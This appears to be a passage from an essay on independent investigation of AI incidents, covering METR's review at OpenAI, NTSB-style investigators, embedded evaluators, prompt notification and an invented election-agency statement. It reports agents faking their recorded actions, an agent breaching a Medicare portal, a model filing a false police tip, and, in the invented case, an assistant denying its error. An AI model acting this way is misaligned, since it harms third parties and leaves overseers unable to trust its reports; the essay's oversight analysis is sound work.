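OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. METR started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon received about 200 more. When METR tried to match messages from the agents' board to these transcripts, it could trace only three of the 15 about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that METR had about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited METR back and supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

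METR learned only on that third visit that agents had successfully faked some of their recorded actions. A report based on the first two visits would have left this out, and readers would have had no reason to suspect it. Outside investigators should therefore always measure how complete their evidence is. OpenAI deserves some credit, because it could have refused to extend the original two days.

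OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR could describe the terms of its work, and it states at the start of the report that, apart from removals mentioned in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. These terms were better than those of June, two months earlier, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the published post.

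METR and OpenAI exchanged drafts and comments for more than three weeks, and OpenAI's comments led to changes in emphasis and tone as well as corrections. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher, but they do know that the pressure was towards a milder report.

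Shortly before the first visit, METR had described what a proper investigation should involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Companies would log every incident in which an agent acted against its users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. METR recommends much wider access than it got.

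| What METR recommends | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | Only the model that played the smaller part |
| Complete transcripts | Slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Retraining without parts of the data, for the most thorough investigations | Outside the agreed questions |

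Only the last two rows could show where the behaviour came from. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. By that standard, the August report was a narrow investigation.

### The demand for an air-accident investigator

Critics of the arrangement objected that a report isn't independent if the company being investigated can redact it and can decline to invite the same investigators next time. Some want a neutral body with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, and a law requiring companies to submit to its investigations after a severe enough incident.

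The NTSB can demand records and testimony, and it decides what its reports say. It still relies on the companies it investigates, because their engineers understand the aircraft best. The companies help establish the facts but take no part in the board's analysis, and they may not publicise the investigation while it is under way. When Boeing spoke to reporters in 2024 about the unfinished investigation of a panel that had blown out of one of its aircraft, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from the investigation. At OpenAI, the company controlled the investigators' access.

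The NTSB also does not assign legal blame, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. An investigator of AI incidents would need similar protection for its reports, or a company's lawyers would tell its engineers to say as little as possible.

The reply to the critics is that no such body exists for AI, and that outsiders learned a great deal without one. If OpenAI had waited for Congress to create an investigator, the only inside account of the agents' reasoning would have been its own. METR also argues that bringing researchers in early is very valuable, even while the company's understanding is still changing. Final reports on air accidents often take more than a year, and in that time an AI company may replace its models several times.

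A voluntary investigation does not rule out a compulsory one later, but it does let a company argue that no law is necessary. When an incident harms people outside the company, a quick investigation based on voluntary access should come first, and an investigator who doesn't need the company's permission should do the rest.

A government body without legal powers needs the company's consent to investigate, too. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. That test was routine, but the institute would have had the same difficulty investigating an incident. The institute has also had an incident of its own, and a body that runs dangerous tests can't investigate neutrally when one of them goes wrong.

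Governments can also abolish an investigator. In 2022 the United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts modelled partly on the NTSB but without the power to compel evidence. In its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board severely criticised Microsoft. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An AI equivalent would need members whom a new government couldn't immediately dismiss.

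### The access that Anthropic and OpenAI offer

In September 2026 both companies promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started on these terms and would publish its results. Six METR staff work at Anthropic on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

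Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September before the terms came out, and argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic bars its evaluators from holding equity in the company, but friendships are harder to rule out in a small field.

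Through METR's access, outsiders have already learned something they couldn't have found out otherwise. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found in the private version of the same report that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was not false, but outsiders could not have known from it how close the estimate was to two.

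OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each has a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

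These terms are narrower than the promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That is a serious limit, because an employee who thinks the company has missed something may not want the company involved. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

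Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge. That seems right. One of the better terms is that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI gives up little by agreeing to this, and readers can then judge how much to trust a reassuring result.

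Neither company set up its programme mainly to investigate incidents, but evaluators who already have desks and accounts could start investigating much sooner than METR did in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have seen the agents' first message boards, if the agreed task covered them.

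### RAND's proposal for a body without states

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study that Microsoft commissioned from the research organisation RAND, proposed a more independent arrangement for investigating cyberattacks. A Global Cyber Attribution Consortium would identify the attackers in major incidents. The study found that investigators had no common method or confidence scale, and often gave the same hacking group different names. Governments made accusations for political reasons and kept the evidence secret, while security companies had a commercial interest in publishing quickly.

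The Consortium would have 20 to 40 expert members from technology companies, universities and research organisations around the world. Governments could volunteer information but could not be members, partly because they would steer the Consortium away from their own operations. Victims would request investigations, and the Consortium would choose which requests to accept. Davis and colleagues suggest that a minority of members could be enough to accept a case, just as four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can decide that the court will hear one. This would make it harder for a majority to avoid an awkward case.

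Small teams would examine the evidence separately before comparing conclusions, and other members would look for faults in the result. The parties concerned would see the findings and have a fixed period to respond. The Consortium would then publish its evidence, level of confidence and any dissent, but would not recommend punishment.

Davis and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Some cases need intelligence that only governments have, and the Consortium would have to admit that it could not reach a conclusion in those. Government funding would undermine its independence, and large contributions from companies could make it look as though the richest members were in charge. Private members can also have ties to governments. They note that critics had accused Kaspersky of ignoring suspected Russian attacks, and that the CIA's investment fund had helped to finance its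 American competitor FireEye. They propose having enough members from different countries that those friendly to any one government cannot control a finding.

Nobody built the Consortium. Microsoft later helped fund the CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 and assists victims of cyber attacks. Governments and security companies still do most of the public naming of attackers.

An AI version of RAND's body would have more trouble getting evidence. The victim of an ordinary cyber attack has much of the evidence and wants somebody to examine it, but after an AI incident the developer holds the most important evidence and may not want an investigation. If Hugging Face had taken its case to such a body in July, the experts would have lacked the agents' reasoning, just as Hugging Face did. RAND's procedures are more useful than its institution, and an invited team could immediately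 adopt separate analysis, published dissents and a fixed period for replies.

### Telling the people affected

An investigation may take months, but the people affected by an incident need to hear about it long before the investigation ends. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

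Anthropic had a similar failure on a smaller scale. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went into spam, so it seems to have done no harm. But Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The police were right to complain even though nothing came of the tip. A false tip about a murder can send detectives to an innocent person's door, and they can't discount it properly unless they know a model invented it. In Australia, the portal's operator needed to know what the agent had accessed and to save its own logs, some of which may be kept for less than three months.

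A delay of this kind can have two causes, which call for different remedies. The company may not have noticed what its model had done, in which case it needs better monitoring, or it may have known and waited. A figure such as "two months" does not show which, so a company should publish three dates: when the model acted, when staff discovered it, and when they told the affected organisation.

A company should notify whoever its agent affected even if it doesn't yet know the cause. A first message to Canberra would have needed only three sentences: "One of our agents entered your portal on this date. Please keep your logs. We do not yet know why it did this." The deadlines in the AI reporting laws cover only reports to officials, though a data-breach law may also apply.

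### A model statement for the polling-date case

The election agency has the same duty to its voters, but it also has a conflict of interest because one of its own staff may have caused the error. It should ask someone both parties accept, such as the state auditor, to check its work. As an invented example, suppose the agency issues its first statement on the Thursday before the election.

| Part | Text |
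|---|---|
| Correction | Polling day is Tuesday. If our assistant told you that it was Wednesday, please ignore that message. |
| What we observed | From Monday to Wednesday the assistant gave the wrong day to 412 voters in District 12. We have found no wrong dates in other districts. The assistant also told a reporter, incorrectly, that it had not done this. Somebody edited the district's documents on Sunday without recording a name or a reason, and we do not yet know what they changed. We have switched the assistant off and contacted all 412 voters. |
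| Who acted | Our assistant sent the messages. Our logs and the model company's records agree. |
| Why it happened | We do not yet know. Tampering is the leading explanation. We are not accusing any person, party or country. |
| What we are withholding | The names and sign-in records of staff who can edit the documents, because we are still interviewing them. The state auditor has read these records and found nothing that contradicts this statement. |
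| What would change our view | We are recovering the log of what the assistant found when it looked up the date. If it found Tuesday, the fault is probably in the model. If it found Wednesday, somebody put the wrong day in the documents. |
| Next update | Friday at 5 pm, even if we have learned nothing new. We will mark and date any correction. |

A second table sets out the explanations.

| Explanation | Likelihood | Confidence | Why we are unsure |
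|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed the documents without permission | Likely (55–80%) | Low | We do not know how often our staff forget to record an edit |
| An authorised member of staff entered the wrong day | Unlikely (20–45%) | Low | We have not spoken to everyone who can edit the documents |
| The model made a mistake | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Low | We have not yet rerun the conversations |
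| The model deceived voters | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Low | Nobody has reliable figures on how often models do this |

These likelihoods extend the earlier calculation to include a clerk's error. The agency gives a clerk's error a starting probability of 5 per cent and lowers that of a mistake by the model from 85 to 80. It assumes that a clerk's error would leave an unexplained edit half the time, and that the denial is as likely as it would be if the model had made a mistake. The probability of tampering then falls from 75 to about 58 per cent, with a clerk's error at 24, a mistake by the model at 15 and deception at 3. The agency still reports deception as "very unlikely" rather than "almost no chance", because the evidence is too weak to support the stronger claim.

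The correction comes first because it is the only part that voters have to act on. Somebody could copy the format and send out a fake correction with another wrong date, so the agency should publish the real one at an address that voters can check.

The observations are detailed, as in the American indictment of five Chinese officers, so that outsiders can find errors. The opposition could cite the figure of 412 voters and the district's name as proof of a plot. But leaving out the district would be worse, because its voters need to know and the opposition would soon find out anyway.

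The statement separates who acted from why because the evidence for each is so different. The company that supplied the model might prefer to merge the two and say that "the agency's assistant" was at fault, as if the agency had developed the model. A campaigner against AI could present "our assistant sent the messages" as proof that the model chose to mislead people.

The table of explanations carries the greatest risk because people can quote it selectively. The governing party could quote "likely" and "tampering", leave out "low confidence", and blame a foreign state. The supplier could quote only the row that rates a mistake by its model "very unlikely". The agency can't prevent this, but it can make the quotations easier to check by putting numerical ranges beside the probability terms, which helped readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. The agency also puts "We do not yet know"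 before the leading explanation. If the auditor disagrees with a rating, the statement should include the dissent, as Davis and colleagues proposed for the Consortium.

The agency itself is the most likely to misuse the part about withheld evidence, because "we are still interviewing staff" can hide carelessness as well as protect an inquiry. Someone outside the agency therefore has to read the withheld records. The redaction statement in METR's report is a good model because the investigators, not the company that made the cuts, vouch for it.

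Directive 203 asks analysts to explain what would change their judgement, which in this case is a log that the agency can probably read within a day. If the agency publishes this explanation, a guilty insider could learn which record to destroy. The agency should therefore give the auditor a copy of the log before publishing anything.

The supplier and both political parties should see the statement at the same time, shortly before everyone else, so that they can point out factual errors, but nobody who sees the draft should have the right to change its conclusions. RAND's proposal included a similar period for replies. This one should last an hour rather than weeks, because voters are waiting and any of the recipients could leak the draft.

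Setting a date for the next update makes it harder to leave a wrong explanation in place. In September 2023 Microsoft published what it believed was the probable root cause of the intrusion into its email service. By November it had told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the post was inaccurate, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Politicians could still treat Friday at 5 pm as a deadline for naming a culprit, so the agency promises only to report what it knows by then.
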